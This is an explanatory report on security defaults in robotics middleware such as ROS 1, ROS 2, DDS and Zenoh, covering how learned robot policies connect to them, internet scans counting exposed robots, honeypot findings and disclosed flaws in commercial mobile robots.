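# Permissive defaults in robotics middleware and the deployment of learned policies

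## What is robotics middleware, and where does a learned policy fit in?

Robotics middleware is software that carries messages between the separate programs that make up a robot's control system. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source middleware and toolset with two generations, ROS 1 and ROS 2. Despite its name, ROS runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux and adds what Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009), in *ROS*, called a "structured communications layer".

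By default, ROS accepts messages from any program that can reach it over the network. Engineers used to write nearly all the programs that act on those messages by hand, but researchers now often include a learned policy, which is a controller trained from data to map observations, such as camera images, to robot actions. As with any controller, anyone who can supply its inputs can influence how the robot moves.

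### Nodes, topics and messages

In ROS, each program in the system is called a node. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), who designed ROS 2, recommend in *Robot Operating System 2* that a robot's software be split into separate components for hardware drivers, perception, control and so on, which share data only through explicit messages. Developers can then reuse a component on another robot, test it alone, and contain a fault in one part of the system. Macenski and colleagues acknowledge that one monolithic program can run more efficiently for any single well-defined problem, and that asynchronous messages make it harder to guarantee that a program behaves identically each time.

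Convenience in the laboratory also mattered a good deal. Quigley and colleagues pointed out that an experiment in which a robot grasps objects by sight needs perhaps a dozen nodes, and that a researcher can leave most of them running all day while restarting only the one whose code is changing. They considered the ease of adding and removing nodes in a running system one of the most powerful features of ROS. Their robots also had several computers on board and a wireless link to more powerful machines elsewhere that handled vision or speech recognition, so ROS was a networked system from the beginning, even for a single robot.

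Nodes exchange most of their data over topics, which are named channels. One node, the producer (ROS calls it the publisher), sends messages on a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cube across a table. A camera node publishes images on one topic, and another node publishes the positions of the arm's joints on a second. The policy node subscribes to both, works out a movement and publishes it as a command on a third topic. A motor controller subscribes to the commands and drives the joints. The first step, publishing camera images to a topic, is a standard teaching example. TU Delft's course manual *ROS core concepts* describes a camera driver that advertises an image topic and a node that looks for coloured blobs, which subscribes using the same topic name and message type.

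The motor controller in this arrangement is not tied to that particular policy node. Any number of nodes may publish on a topic, and the ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page calls the system "anonymous", meaning that a subscriber normally handles a message without regard to which publisher sent it, although a programmer can have it look up the sender. This lets developers replace one camera driver with another without changing the policy node. They can also record the camera's messages and play them back later into a different set of nodes, a use that Quigley and colleagues built into ROS 1 for research on perception. Playback works because the receiving node handles recorded messages exactly as it would handle live ones.

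Topics suit continuous streams. For other work ROS 2 offers services, in which one node sends a request and gets a response, and actions, which handle longer jobs with progress reports and the option to cancel. (The ROS term is unfortunate here, since an "action" in robot learning means a single movement command.)

### How nodes find one another

Before the camera's images can reach the policy, the two nodes have to locate each other. In ROS 1, they do this through the master, a central program that keeps track of all the nodes. As Chen, Der and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, the policy node queries the master about the image topic, the master returns the addresses of the nodes that publish on it, and the policy node contacts those nodes directly. The images never pass through the master. Quigley and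 colleagues avoided a central data server because it would have sent traffic back and forth across the slow wireless link even when both nodes were on the same side of it. The master was still a single point of failure, which Macenski and colleagues list among the limitations that led to ROS 2.

ROS 2 has no master, so its nodes find one another through discovery. When a node starts up, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Discovery* page, it advertises its presence to other nodes on the network that share its domain, a number that separates one group of ROS 2 nodes from another. Those nodes reply with information about themselves, and the middleware makes the appropriate connections. Nodes repeat the advertisement periodically so that new nodes can connect, and they announce when they go offline. No person has to approve any of this, and by default nodes look for others on every host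 on the same subnet, according to the documentation's *Improved Dynamic Discovery* page.

The software underneath is usually an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard for messaging. Several vendors sell or give away implementations, and DDS's network protocol, RTPS, defines the format of the messages they send. Macenski and colleagues chose DDS over other messaging systems partly because it already had distributed discovery and a security standard. ROS 2 users can turn on this security through a set of features called SROS2. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors* page, eProsima's Fast DDS is the default, but ROS 2 now also fully supports Zenoh, a protocol outside the DDS family.

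### What a learned policy replaces

An engineer who designed the cube-pushing controller by hand would probably build a chain of nodes. One would find the cube in the image and publish its position in metres, another would plan a path for the arm, and a third would turn the path into joint movements. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "explicit models" and argues that errors compound from stage to stage, the physics is oversimplified, and each new setting demands more expert work. A learned policy replaces much of the chain with one trained function.

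In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write that function as π(A | o). The observation o contains images from one or more cameras, an instruction in ordinary language, and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. A is a sequence of H future actions, and π gives the probability of each possible sequence given o. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this kind. Its developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data until it outputs actions. The name dates from Google's 2023 model RT-2, which expressed robot movements as text tokens. RT-2 had up to 55 billion parameters; most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion, and some have fewer than one billion.

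The change makes the robot's behaviour harder to check. The hand-designed chain publishes the cube's estimated position as a separate message, which an engineer can check with a tape measure. Many VLAs go from pixels to movement without publishing any such estimate. Kadam and Parsa describe exceptions in hierarchical designs, where one model passes a written subtask or a drawn path to another and engineers can inspect these intermediate steps.

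Robots that run a learned policy still use hand-designed software. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on robots that use large pretrained models, places a separate control stage after the policy to convert the policy's actions into motions the hardware can perform. Middleware carries the messages between these stages.

*A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline* (Kappel, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system similar to the cube-pushing example, built on a Franka FR3 arm and using ROS 2 actions instead of topics. A client sends the current camera image to an inference server, where the policy returns eight small displacements of the arm's gripper, each with a setting for open or closed. A second client forwards these to a controller server, which adds each displacement to the previous target position, starting from the gripper's actual position. A conventional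 path planner converts the targets into joint movements, and the cycle repeats with a new image. The trained policy succeeded in 6 of 20 trials. The team attributed this to the small number of demonstrations and to lighting that changed between training and testing, but could not separate the two effects. Twenty trials are too few to settle much about the policy, but they show the whole system working on real hardware, with a conventional planner and controller between the policy and the joints.

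Those eight displacements form an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that a policy outputs at once. The robot may execute only some of them before switching to a new chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a study of delay in VLAs, the policy predicts ten actions and the robot executes five. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calls the number of actions executed per chunk the execution horizon. Chunks make motion smoother, and the robot doesn't have to wait before every step, but each chunk is based on a single observation. At ten actions a second, five actions take half a second, all based on one look at the table. Computing time adds to this delay, and *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts.

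### Policy servers and robots without ROS

A VLA generally needs more computing power than a robot carries. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, all the main models whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or in the cloud. Small embedded computers like those inside robots appeared only as the local half of a split system. RT-2 ran in a cloud service that the robot queried over the network one to three times a second. For π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, the developers reported 73 milliseconds per chunk with the processor on board and 86 milliseconds with it off board and connected to their mobile robot over Wi-Fi. Such a small delay makes it easy to keep the model off the robot.

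The program at the far end of such a link is a policy server, which receives observations and returns a learned policy's actions. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes one. A client program on the robot executes actions from a queue. When the queue falls below a set fraction of a full chunk, the client sends the latest observation to the server. The robot continues with its remaining actions while the server computes. When the new chunk arrives, the client merges it into the queue, replacing or blending the steps that overlap. Hugging Face reported that tasks finished about twice as fast as when the robot paused for each chunk, with a similar success rate.

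This design comes from LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning, and does not use ROS. Its client and server communicate over gRPC, a general-purpose system for calls between programs. LeRobot's own Python middleware also connects directly to the control software of two common makes of low-cost motor. The library is popular with people who build inexpensive arms, one of which costs about €225 in parts, and Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 datasets shared in its format by September 2025. A hobbyist's arm may therefore run a VLA without ROS, while a laboratory may run ROS on the robot and use a separate link to the policy server, which the protections ROS 2 offers for its own messages do not cover.

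ROS developers are adding support for learned policies. The Open Source Robotics Alliance's *OSRA and ROS community advance Physical AI and real-time generalist robotics* (2025) announced a group that is writing open standards for interfaces and data pipelines in this area. In May 2026, the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* announced a way to publish and receive messages without copying their data on and off a graphics processor, which helps nodes that run neural networks on camera images.

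### Permissive defaults and trust in the producer

A permissive default is a setting, such as discovery across a whole subnet, that allows access or accepts data without a check unless someone changes it. In a trust-the-producer design, the receiver treats a well-formed message as true because a producer sent it. The two often occur together but need different fixes. An administrator can change a default in the configuration, but trust in the producer is part of the receiving node's code, so a motor controller that carries out every valid command will keep doing so after the administrator has locked down the network.

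A well-formed message can still contain wrong values. ROS 2 enforces the type of each field, such as whether it holds a whole number, but the ROS 2 documentation acknowledges that no automated mechanism enforces what the field means. It gives the example of a motion sensor that must report rotation in radians per second. A driver that wrote degrees per second into the same field would pass the type check with values about 57 times too large. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a system in which AI agents operate robots through ROS 2, units and coordinate frames differ from robot to robot, and the agent finds them in written documentation.

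Robot security involves three separate questions that are easily confused: who may connect, who sent a message, and whether the message is true. On the cube-pushing robot, the first question is whether a stranger's laptop on the same Wi-Fi can join the system and publish on the command topic. A firewall or a list of permitted nodes can control who connects. The second question matters once two nodes publish on the image topic, because the policy node then needs some proof, such as a cryptographic signature, of which images came from the camera driver.

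Neither measure ensures that the image correctly shows where objects are relative to the arm. If someone knocks the camera's mount a few centimetres to the left, the authorised camera node will still publish genuine, unaltered images, but the policy may send the arm to where the cube would be if the camera had not moved.

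## What does ROS accept by default, and why?

A newly installed ROS system does not check who may connect or who sent a message. ROS 1 has no built-in way to make these checks, and ROS 2 has one that is off by default. The default settings also let several programs command the same motor and accept commands however old they are, which can cause accidents even without an attacker.

### ROS 1 trusts every node

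A ROS 1 node joins the system by contacting the master. According to Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project*, which searched the internet for exposed robots, the master "trusts all nodes that connect to it". Nodes need no password or certificate to connect. ROS 1 also lacks access controls, so an administrator can't allow a node to read camera images while forbidding it to send motor commands, and anyone who reaches the master can potentially do both.

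ROS 1 also sends messages unencrypted by default. A separate project called SROS adds TLS, the encryption that protects web pages, but a standard installation does not include it.

ROS 1 nodes find each other through the master. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* page explains that ROS 1 would then connect any publisher and subscriber that used the same topic and message type. If a student on the laboratory network starts a node that publishes joint commands on the cube-pushing arm's command topic, the motor controller will connect to it just as it connected to the policy node.

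Users therefore have to protect ROS at the network level. Brown University advised users to keep ROS off the internet or behind a firewall. A firewall that blocks only the master prevents outsiders from finding the system, but it does not stop all ROS traffic, because nodes exchange data over other connections.

### ROS 2 leaves its security off

ROS 2 can use three parts of the DDS security standard. Authentication verifies the identity of each participant, access control limits the topics it may read or write, and cryptography encrypts and signs the messages. ROS 2 enables none of them by default, according to the design document for these features, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019).

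ROS 2 has a master switch for its security features. According to the ROS 2 security documentation, the features stay off until the switch is turned on, "even when the proper security files are present". A team could generate security files, including keys and certificates, for every node, copy them to the robot and still run it unprotected because nobody had changed the switch.

A second setting controls what happens when security is on but a process has no usable security files. By default, ROS 2 uses the "permissive" strategy and the process starts without protection, whereas with "Enforce" it does not start. The setting is case-sensitive, and ROS 2 treats any value other than "Enforce" as permissive, so an administrator who types "enforce" gets the permissive strategy.

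The permissive strategy makes some mistakes easy to notice and others hard. Fazzari explains that protected and unprotected participants do not communicate with each other. If only the motor controller lacks its security files, it won't receive the policy's commands, so the arm will stay still and someone will probably investigate. Until then, the controller can accept commands from any other unprotected process on the network.

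If the administrator has given the wrong location for all the files, every process starts unprotected, they all communicate with one another, and the robot pushes cubes as usual. The team may wrongly believe that it has secured the robot. With "Enforce", either mistake would stop the affected processes at launch, when an engineer is likely to be watching.

### How far discovery reaches

Discovery across the whole subnet is still the default in Lyrical, the ROS 2 release of May 2026. According to the ROS 2 documentation, a user can narrow discovery by limiting it to the same machine, switching it off, or listing particular addresses where nodes should look for others.

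Because the search is so wide, colleagues can interfere with each other's systems. In *Proposal : Restrict DDS to localhost by default*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, the first user complained that this was "super easy" to do without noticing, had happened to their team "a lot", and was hard to debug. Giving each robot its own domain number helps, but on a large network somebody has to track which numbers are taken.

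Another participant pointed out that ROS 2 does not require node names to be unique, which makes it harder to trace "phantom messages" to their source. A third described an organisation that tells its developers to restrict discovery to their own machines. A couple of times a year someone forgets, and the resulting broadcast traffic slows the wired network and brings down the Wi-Fi.

These anecdotes show that a laboratory can have the problem even when everyone on its network is trustworthy. They come from one discussion, so they don't show how often such accidents happen or whether one has ever caused a robot to move.

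One reply noted that a same-machine default would restore ROS 1's behaviour, where a node looks for a master on its own computer unless a user directs it elsewhere. So although ROS 2 added optional security, it made accidental connections easier. Its developers tried to restrict the default for the 2023 Iron release but gave up because some of their tests failed. The ROS 2 code documentation page *Function rcl_get_automatic_discovery_range* still describes a same-machine default as intended for future versions.

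The ROS 2 Release Team has promised to support Lyrical until May 2031, and robots built on it will have the subnet-wide default unless their developers change that setting.

### Zenoh's defaults

Users who replace DDS with Zenoh get different defaults. They have to select Zenoh themselves, since ROS 2's *Lyrical Luth* page still lists Fast DDS as the default. In the forum thread *Upcomming RMW Feature Freeze*, one user wrote that they had thought the next long-term release would use Zenoh.

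Zenoh nodes find one another through a router, a program that the user starts on the robot, rather than by searching the subnet. ROS 2's *Zenoh* page warns that nodes cannot find each other without it. By default, all discovery and communication stay within one machine, according to the April 2025 instructions for *rmw_zenoh*, the package that connects ROS 2 to Zenoh. To connect two machines, a user has to configure one machine's router to connect to the other's. Enoch's introductory slides, *RMW Zenoh* (2025), list preventing "uncontrolled communications" and having a single place to set access rules among the reasons for this design.

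This default protects against accidental connections more than deliberate ones. Enoch's slides show that ordinary nodes use only the machine's internal connection, while the router listens on every network interface. A user on another computer can therefore join the robot's system by configuring a node to connect to that router, without changing anything on the robot.

The router's default connection is also unencrypted. Zenoh's *Security* specification explains that the protocol adds no encryption or signatures of its own when the underlying connection is insecure.

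Zenoh offers protection to those who configure it. The ROS package *zenoh_security_tools*, available for Lyrical, uses keys and access policies made with SROS2 to generate Zenoh configuration files that turn on authentication, encryption and access control. These files replace the usual ROS 2 security settings, so a team that moves a protected robot from DDS to Zenoh has to set up its protection again. The ROS 2 setting for discovery range does not work with Zenoh either.

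### Several producers on one command topic

A developer might start a new version of the cube-pushing policy after forgetting that the old one is still running on another workstation. Both versions would then publish on the arm's command topic.

If two policies send commands to a robot arm on the same topic, ROS 2 will connect both to the arm's motor controller. It decides whether to connect a publisher and a subscriber by comparing only their settings, and other publishers make no difference, according to the ROS 2 page on quality of service. None of the settings listed there reserves a topic for one publisher or ranks one publisher above another. If the controller executes each command as it arrives, the arm will jerk back and forth between the two policies' targets.

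Both programs in this example belong to the laboratory, and every command is valid. Authentication would not prevent the conflict if the administrator had given both versions permission to publish commands.

Developers often want more than one producer on a topic. For example, a person with a joystick may need to take over from a robot's navigation software, and it is convenient if both can use the same topic. ROS 2 can notify a node when a new publisher connects to a topic it subscribes to, so a developer could make the motor controller stop when a second producer appears. But the developer has to write that response and decide which producer takes priority.

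### Late and missing messages

In ROS 2, quality of service settings control how messages travel between nodes. The deadline setting is the longest expected gap between consecutive messages on a topic. The lifespan setting is how long a message may take to arrive before ROS 2 considers it stale and silently drops it. Both are unspecified by default, which the middleware usually treats as infinitely long.

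The other defaults favour delivering every message. A publisher uses "reliable" delivery, which may resend a message until it gets through, and ROS 2 keeps the last ten messages in a queue.

Holding messages until the link recovers is sensible for a log file but questionable for motor commands. If a policy sends ten commands a second over Wi-Fi and the link fails for one second, the motor controller may then receive up to ten commands in quick succession, the oldest about a second old. With a message lifespan of 200 milliseconds, only the newest two or so would be delivered.

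Camera images can go stale in the same way. The recommended ROS 2 settings for sensor data use a shorter queue than the general defaults and don't resend lost messages, because most applications need the latest reading more than a complete set. But a programmer has to choose these settings. A policy node that keeps the defaults may receive an image half a second late, and it will compute a new action chunk from that image unless its code compares the image's timestamp with the clock.

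Without a deadline, a node also gets no warning when messages stop. If the policy node hangs while a mobile robot is driving at half a metre per second, whether the robot stops depends on its motor controller's code. Setting a deadline would let the controller react, but ROS 2 only reports the missed deadline, so the developer has to write the code that stops the robot.

Adding a deadline to the motor controller alone doesn't work, because ROS 2 connects two nodes only if the publisher offers at least what the subscriber requests, and a publisher with default settings offers no deadline. The controller will therefore receive nothing from a policy node with default settings until someone changes that node as well. This is safe because the arm won't move, but a developer in a hurry may well fix the problem by removing the deadline.

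According to the ROS 2 page, the defaults keep network behaviour similar to ROS 1's to make the transition easier. ROS 1 had no equivalent to a deadline or a lifespan. The designers were aware of the danger of old messages elsewhere, since the same page warns that a restarted service could receive outdated requests and recommends a setting that prevents this.

### Web bridges

A web bridge is a node that lets programs outside ROS, usually web pages, exchange messages with the robot. It is useful for a dashboard that shows camera images or a button that sends the robot home. It also opens the system to machines that discovery does not reach, since a browser needs only a network connection to the bridge.

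One such bridge, rosbridge, converts text messages from a browser into ROS messages and back. In 2013, its developers added an optional login through a separate package called rosauth. The ROS wiki page for rosauth shows that users had to turn the login on when they started the bridge.

The ROS 2 version of rosbridge has no login option. According to its ROS changelog, the maintainers removed the login in August 2021 because nobody was maintaining rosauth for ROS 2, and rosauth's absence from recent ROS 2 releases was delaying rosbridge releases. They also considered the feature old and "not commonly used". The launch settings listed in the ROS package index for the August 2026 version include none for a login. By default, encryption is off and the filters that can limit which topics a browser may use are empty.

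According to the ROS changelog, contributors introduced those filters in a release of January 2017. In the same release, a contributor who had found that the bridge published no topics, and thought that "something is broken", changed the default to allow all topics so that everything would work "out of the box". The contributor noted that users who wanted a more secure setup could change the default. In May 2026, the maintainers separated reading from publishing in the filters, which lets a team show camera images on a web page without accepting motor commands from it, though the team again has to configure this.

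Foxglove's bridge, another common choice, has similar defaults. With the settings listed in the ROS package index, it listens on every network interface without encryption, exposes every topic, and allows clients to publish. Remote access through Foxglove's own platform is off by default and uses a token to authenticate the robot.

A bridge weakens SROS2's protection. The motor controller receives a browser's command from the bridge node, so checking the sender's identity can confirm only that the bridge sent it. If the bridge has permission to publish commands and accepts any browser, anyone who can connect to it can publish commands too. A team that needs a login has to put one in front of the bridge, for example by requiring a virtual private network.

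### Why the designers chose these defaults

Robotics researchers constantly try out new hardware and software, keep what works and discard the rest. Fazzari gives this as the reason for ROS's flexibility, which in ROS 1 "was valued above all else, at the cost of security". If each node needed a certificate and a list of permitted topics, a researcher trying another camera driver would have to issue new ones before the first test, and again whenever a node began to use another topic.

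ROS 2 was meant to keep this flexibility and let users add security when they needed it. Fazzari acknowledges that setting up that security "involves a lot of new technology", including certificates and signed permission files. If security were on by default, a beginner would have to handle all of this, or rely on tools that hide it, before two example programs could exchange a message.

The permissive defaults also depend on a closed network. On an isolated laboratory network, anyone who can connect to the robot probably already has physical access to it, and an intruder in the building could do more damage by tampering with the hardware. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist who worked on the internet scans, told Brown University in 2018 that the designers of ROS "explicitly left security to the end users".

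Some of these defaults have causes other than convenience for researchers. The discovery range stayed wide because tests failed, the quality-of-service defaults imitate an older system, and rosbridge lost its login because nobody was maintaining a package it needed. In these cases a safer setting existed or was feasible, but the obstacle was compatibility or the limited time of a few maintainers.

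Security researchers questioned ROS's permissive defaults early. In 2012, Jarrod McClean and colleagues took a small car-like robot running ROS to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and invited attendees to find weaknesses in it. Their 2013 paper was one of the first security assessments of ROS, published before serious work on ROS 2 had begun.

The Brown researchers objected less to the software than to the assumption about networks. On their project page, they answered "No" to the question of whether ROS was broken, explaining that it provides a way to pass messages and that users must keep unauthorised people out. At the time, the team knew of no real-world attacks on ROS, but its scans found robots that anyone on the internet could reach. One was from Tellex's own laboratory. Her group had put it online for a demonstration and, Brown University reported, forgotten to secure it again afterwards.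 It is unreasonable to expect every other laboratory to remember this step when one that studies exposed robots did not.

The project page also suggested rosbridge, SROS and ROS 2 to users who wanted more security. But rosbridge no longer has a login, and ROS 2 protects only users who configure its security features.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) puts more of the blame on the companies that sell robots, arguing that they are not accountable for security and so shift the burden to end users. Mayoral-Vilches joined the group that started ROS 2 in 2014 and later turned to security research, and the robot security company Alias Robotics supported his thesis. A security company has an interest in that conclusion, but ROS's defaults do leave security to users. A researcher who assembles a robot from ROS packages can at least read the documentation and change the settings,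 while someone who buys a finished robot may not know that it runs ROS.

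## How many exposed robots have been found?

Each time researchers have searched the whole internet for ROS 1, they have found about 100 to 200 systems. Two other teams searched for DDS, which most ROS 2 systems use. They got replies from a few hundred addresses but could not tell how many belonged to robots. Nobody appears to have published a dedicated census of ROS 2.

An internet scan cannot detect robots on private networks. Official advisories show that some commercial robots accepted unauthenticated messages there too, and that their makers have fixed only some of the flaws.

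### Brown University's scans, 2017–18

*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) describes three scans run from Brown University between December 2017 and January 2018. Each took seven weekdays and covered all public IPv4 addresses, about 3.7 billion. The team looked for ROS 1 masters on the standard port and requested little more than the names of topics, services and parameters from those that responded. The scans found 144, 122 and 102 computers running a master. More than 70% were on university or research institution networks.

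The researchers did not read sensor data from strangers' robots or send them movement commands, so they relied mainly on those names to judge what each host was. They counted a host as a robot if it had topics for both a sensor and an actuator and showed no sign of a simulator.

| What the host appeared to be | First scan | Second scan | Third scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with sensors and actuators | 19 | 13 | 12 |
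| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| Actuators only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Simulation | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| Master with nothing else running | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Other recognisable services | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Unclassified | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 144 | 122 | 102 |

About one host in eight met the definition of a robot, and roughly half of all hosts were simulations or empty masters. The definition may be too strict, since a robot whose arm controller was off during the scan would count as "sensors only". Of the hosts the team could match between scans, 25 changed category as users started and stopped programs. The robots included small wheeled Turtlebots, drones, a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot and a device that moved a dummy fruit fly.

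The team tested two robots, with their owners' consent, to find out whether an open master gave access to the machine. One was Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington, which was online at the time because of an important demonstration. From Brown, the researchers viewed its camera images at 1.5 frames a second, played sounds through its speech system and turned its neck. They could not turn the neck until the Washington laboratory sent them an unpublished file describing the format of that command, though many other ROS commands have standard, public formats. The laboratory said that some out-of-range values could have damaged the neck.

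The second robot was a two-armed Baxter that the researchers had left reachable in their own laboratory for several months after a project ended. The router blocked the connections they needed to view its camera feeds, but they could still send positions to its joints and change its arm controller's settings. An intruder could therefore have moved the robot without seeing who was standing next to it.

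In November 2017, the team also searched for the web bridge rosbridge and found 15 instances. Eleven were on cloud providers' networks, where a physical robot is unlikely to be.

Alias Robotics' *Researchers publish a tool to hunt for hackable robots* gives a similar figure from about six months after Brown published its results. The company found 106 ROS systems, 52 of them in the United States. Some were empty or simulated, but others were robots in industrial settings, including one that sorted waste. The announcement also reports almost 9,000 insecure industrial routers. Some of those routers may have been connected to robots, but the company did not count them.

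### The rise in 2023

Nearly six years after Brown's scans, Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, repeated them with the same general procedure. In three scans between September and November 2023, they found 202, 196 and 185 ROS 1 hosts. The average was 194, compared with 123 in Brown's scans.

Home cleaning robots account for about four-fifths of that rise. Brown's results contained none, while the Irvine team found an average of 57. The team recognised them from the computers' names and from topics that mentioned cleaning modes and maps. A few were robot vacuums made by ILIFE. Most of the computers were named only after a chip maker or an operating system, which does not reveal the robot's brand. Without the cleaning robots, the three counts would have been 146, 131 and 135, not far above Brown's.

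The Irvine scans also found an average of 10 autonomous vehicles, 8 drones, 7 copies of the ROS tutorials and 31 simulations. Another 82 hosts fitted none of these types. Chen and colleagues called every host without signs of a simulator "likely physical", including those 82. Some of the 82 may have had no robot attached, since about a quarter of Brown's hosts were empty masters and the Irvine results have no separate category for these.

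The share of hosts at research institutions fell from about 70% to about 35%. In absolute numbers, this means a fall from roughly 86 hosts to 68, while the number elsewhere more than tripled, from about 37 to 126. Laboratories may have become a little more careful, but most of the change came from robots outside them. (The researchers judged location by who operated the network, so a student's robot on a home connection would count as outside.)

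### Scans for DDS

ROS 2 has no master to search for, so a scanner has to look for DDS. In *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues describe a month-long scan by staff of Trend Micro, Alias Robotics and two other companies, who also reported flaws in DDS software to its vendors in 2021. They sent discovery messages across the IPv4 internet and received answers from 643 hosts, excluding obvious decoys. The hosts were in 34 countries, and about 45% belonged to universities and research centres. Another 30% were on the networks of private internet providers, whose customers could be almost anyone.

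These hosts were not necessarily ROS 2 robots. About two-thirds ran an eProsima product, the forerunner of the Fast DDS software that ROS 2 now uses by default, but Maggi and colleagues list air traffic control towers and the Spanish army among Fast DDS's users. Some of the hosts were clearly something else. Replies from one Swedish internet provider's network mentioned telecoms equipment, and the team concluded that the provider used DDS to manage its customers' broadband devices.

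More detailed queries might have identified the other hosts. The team decided against sending them, partly because an unexpected message could disturb a machine controlling something in the physical world.

In December 2023, a group at the Technical University of Denmark scanned for eight protocols common in connected devices and industrial systems, including RTPS, the network protocol of DDS. *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices* (Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports 708 RTPS nodes, here meaning DDS participants and not ROS programs.

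The 708 nodes cannot be compared directly with the earlier figure of 643, which counts addresses. The nodes shared only 233 addresses, so by that measure the number fell by almost two-thirds. That may not be a real decline, because the teams used different probes and filters. They also found a different mix of software. OpenSplice, an older DDS product, accounted for more than half of the nodes in the Danish scan but only about a fifth of the addresses in the earlier one.

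The Danish team's probe did not join any DDS system or read topic names, so it could not distinguish a robot from other equipment. The researchers did identify several devices that monitored or controlled railways. They classed all 708 nodes as neglected because they replied to an unauthenticated probe, but acknowledged that the scale of the risk was unclear.

More recent scans have counted other kinds of exposed systems. Censys (2026), a company that scans the internet continuously, reported more than 294,000 addresses that exposed one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, reported flat counts for industrial control systems. Chen and colleagues ran out of time to scan for ROS 2 and left it to future work, and nobody seems to have done it since.

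### What the counts leave out

Many hosts appear in one scan and are gone by the next. Of the hosts found in the three Irvine scans, 61 appeared in all three, 80 in two and 240 in only one. DeMarinis and colleagues saw the same pattern and thought that many robots came online for a few hours or days at a time. A single scan therefore finds fewer robots than are exposed over a year.

Adding up the hosts from several scans would overstate the total, however, because a computer's address can change. One machine name appeared in Brown's data at three addresses. The machine, which may have been a laptop that somebody took home, was running a simulator at two addresses on a university's networks. At the third, on a home internet connection nearby, its master was empty.

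Home routers hide robots from these scans. A router normally lets devices in the house open connections to the internet but blocks connections from outside, unless someone configures it to forward them. The cleaning robots that the Irvine team found must have had no such router in front of them, or one that let outside connections through, so they are probably a small fraction of the cleaning robots that run ROS. DeMarinis and colleagues warn against relying on a router for security because people can misconfigure it, as they themselves did with their Baxter robot.

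The ROS scans also missed masters running on non-standard ports and robots with only an IPv6 address. An earlier survey of industrial robot users by Quarta, Maggi and colleagues, which the Brown team cites, suggests that exposure could be more common than the ROS scans indicate. In that survey, 30% of respondents had robots accessible from the internet, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment.

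Internet scans probably miss more exposed robots on local networks than anywhere else. Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot on the same Wi-Fi as its visitors' phones. If the robot runs ROS 2 with default settings, any of those phones could in principle exchange messages with it, but a scan from outside the network would not find it. To count such robots, researchers would need permission to look inside thousands of private networks.

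None of the scans recorded whether a robot was running a learned policy. A policy server that communicates outside ROS, such as LeRobot's, would not have appeared in a ROS scan.

### Reachable is not the same as attacked

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out whether anyone was looking for robots to attack. In November and December 2023, they ran 38 decoy hosts on cloud servers around the world, each with a small ROS 1 system and a small ROS 2 system, and recorded all incoming traffic. The decoys received more than 4,000 packets, about three per decoy per day, from over 220 addresses. None of the traffic to the ROS 1 systems used the protocol needed to communicate with a ROS master.

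Some of the traffic was probably hostile, but its senders were looking for other software. More than 400 packets were attempts to reach remote desktop programs, and one sender tried to exploit a well-known flaw in a logging library before probing for vulnerable web pages.

The ROS 2 systems did receive messages intended for DDS. Most came from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. One came from the Technical University of Denmark, and Chen and colleagues could not work out its purpose. It was probably part of the scan by Yaben and colleagues, who were searching for RTPS from that university in the same weeks.

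This is modest evidence that criminals were not hunting for ROS robots in late 2023. The decoys ran for at most two months, and the ROS 2 systems for less. They also had little to attract an attacker, because each ran the standard ROS tutorial, in which one node sends a line of text to another every second, and exposed no camera or motor.

Owners may not notice an intruder, since someone who only watches a robot's camera leaves no visible sign and many owners do not know their devices are reachable. Yaben and colleagues notified 30 organisations and internet providers in Denmark about exposed devices of all kinds. Only five replied, and some of those had been unaware of the exposure.

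They also checked their results against GreyNoise, a service that records which internet addresses scan or attack others, and found reports on six of the addresses that exposed RTPS. The reports do not show that anyone attacked those machines through DDS, because an intruder could have taken them over through some other program.

### Mobile Industrial Robots

ROS's permissive defaults have also reached commercial products. The Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes wheeled robots that carry pallets and other loads. Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack* reports that MiR had produced more than 5,000 of them for factories, warehouses and hospitals in over 60 countries.

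In June 2020, Alias Robotics disclosed that several MiR robot models used ROS's default packages without authentication. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10272* (2020), an entry in a public database of software flaws, anyone with access to the robot's internal networks could take control of it.

CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, later confirmed this in *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* (ICSA-21-280-02), an advisory issued in October 2021. The advisory covers ten flaws, the worst of which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

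Alias Robotics' *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* describes months of failed contact with the manufacturer, MiR, after which Alias Robotics published its findings without waiting for its usual 90-day deadline. The post also offers customers the company's own protection software as a solution, so Alias stood to gain from the publicity, but MiR has confirmed the central finding.

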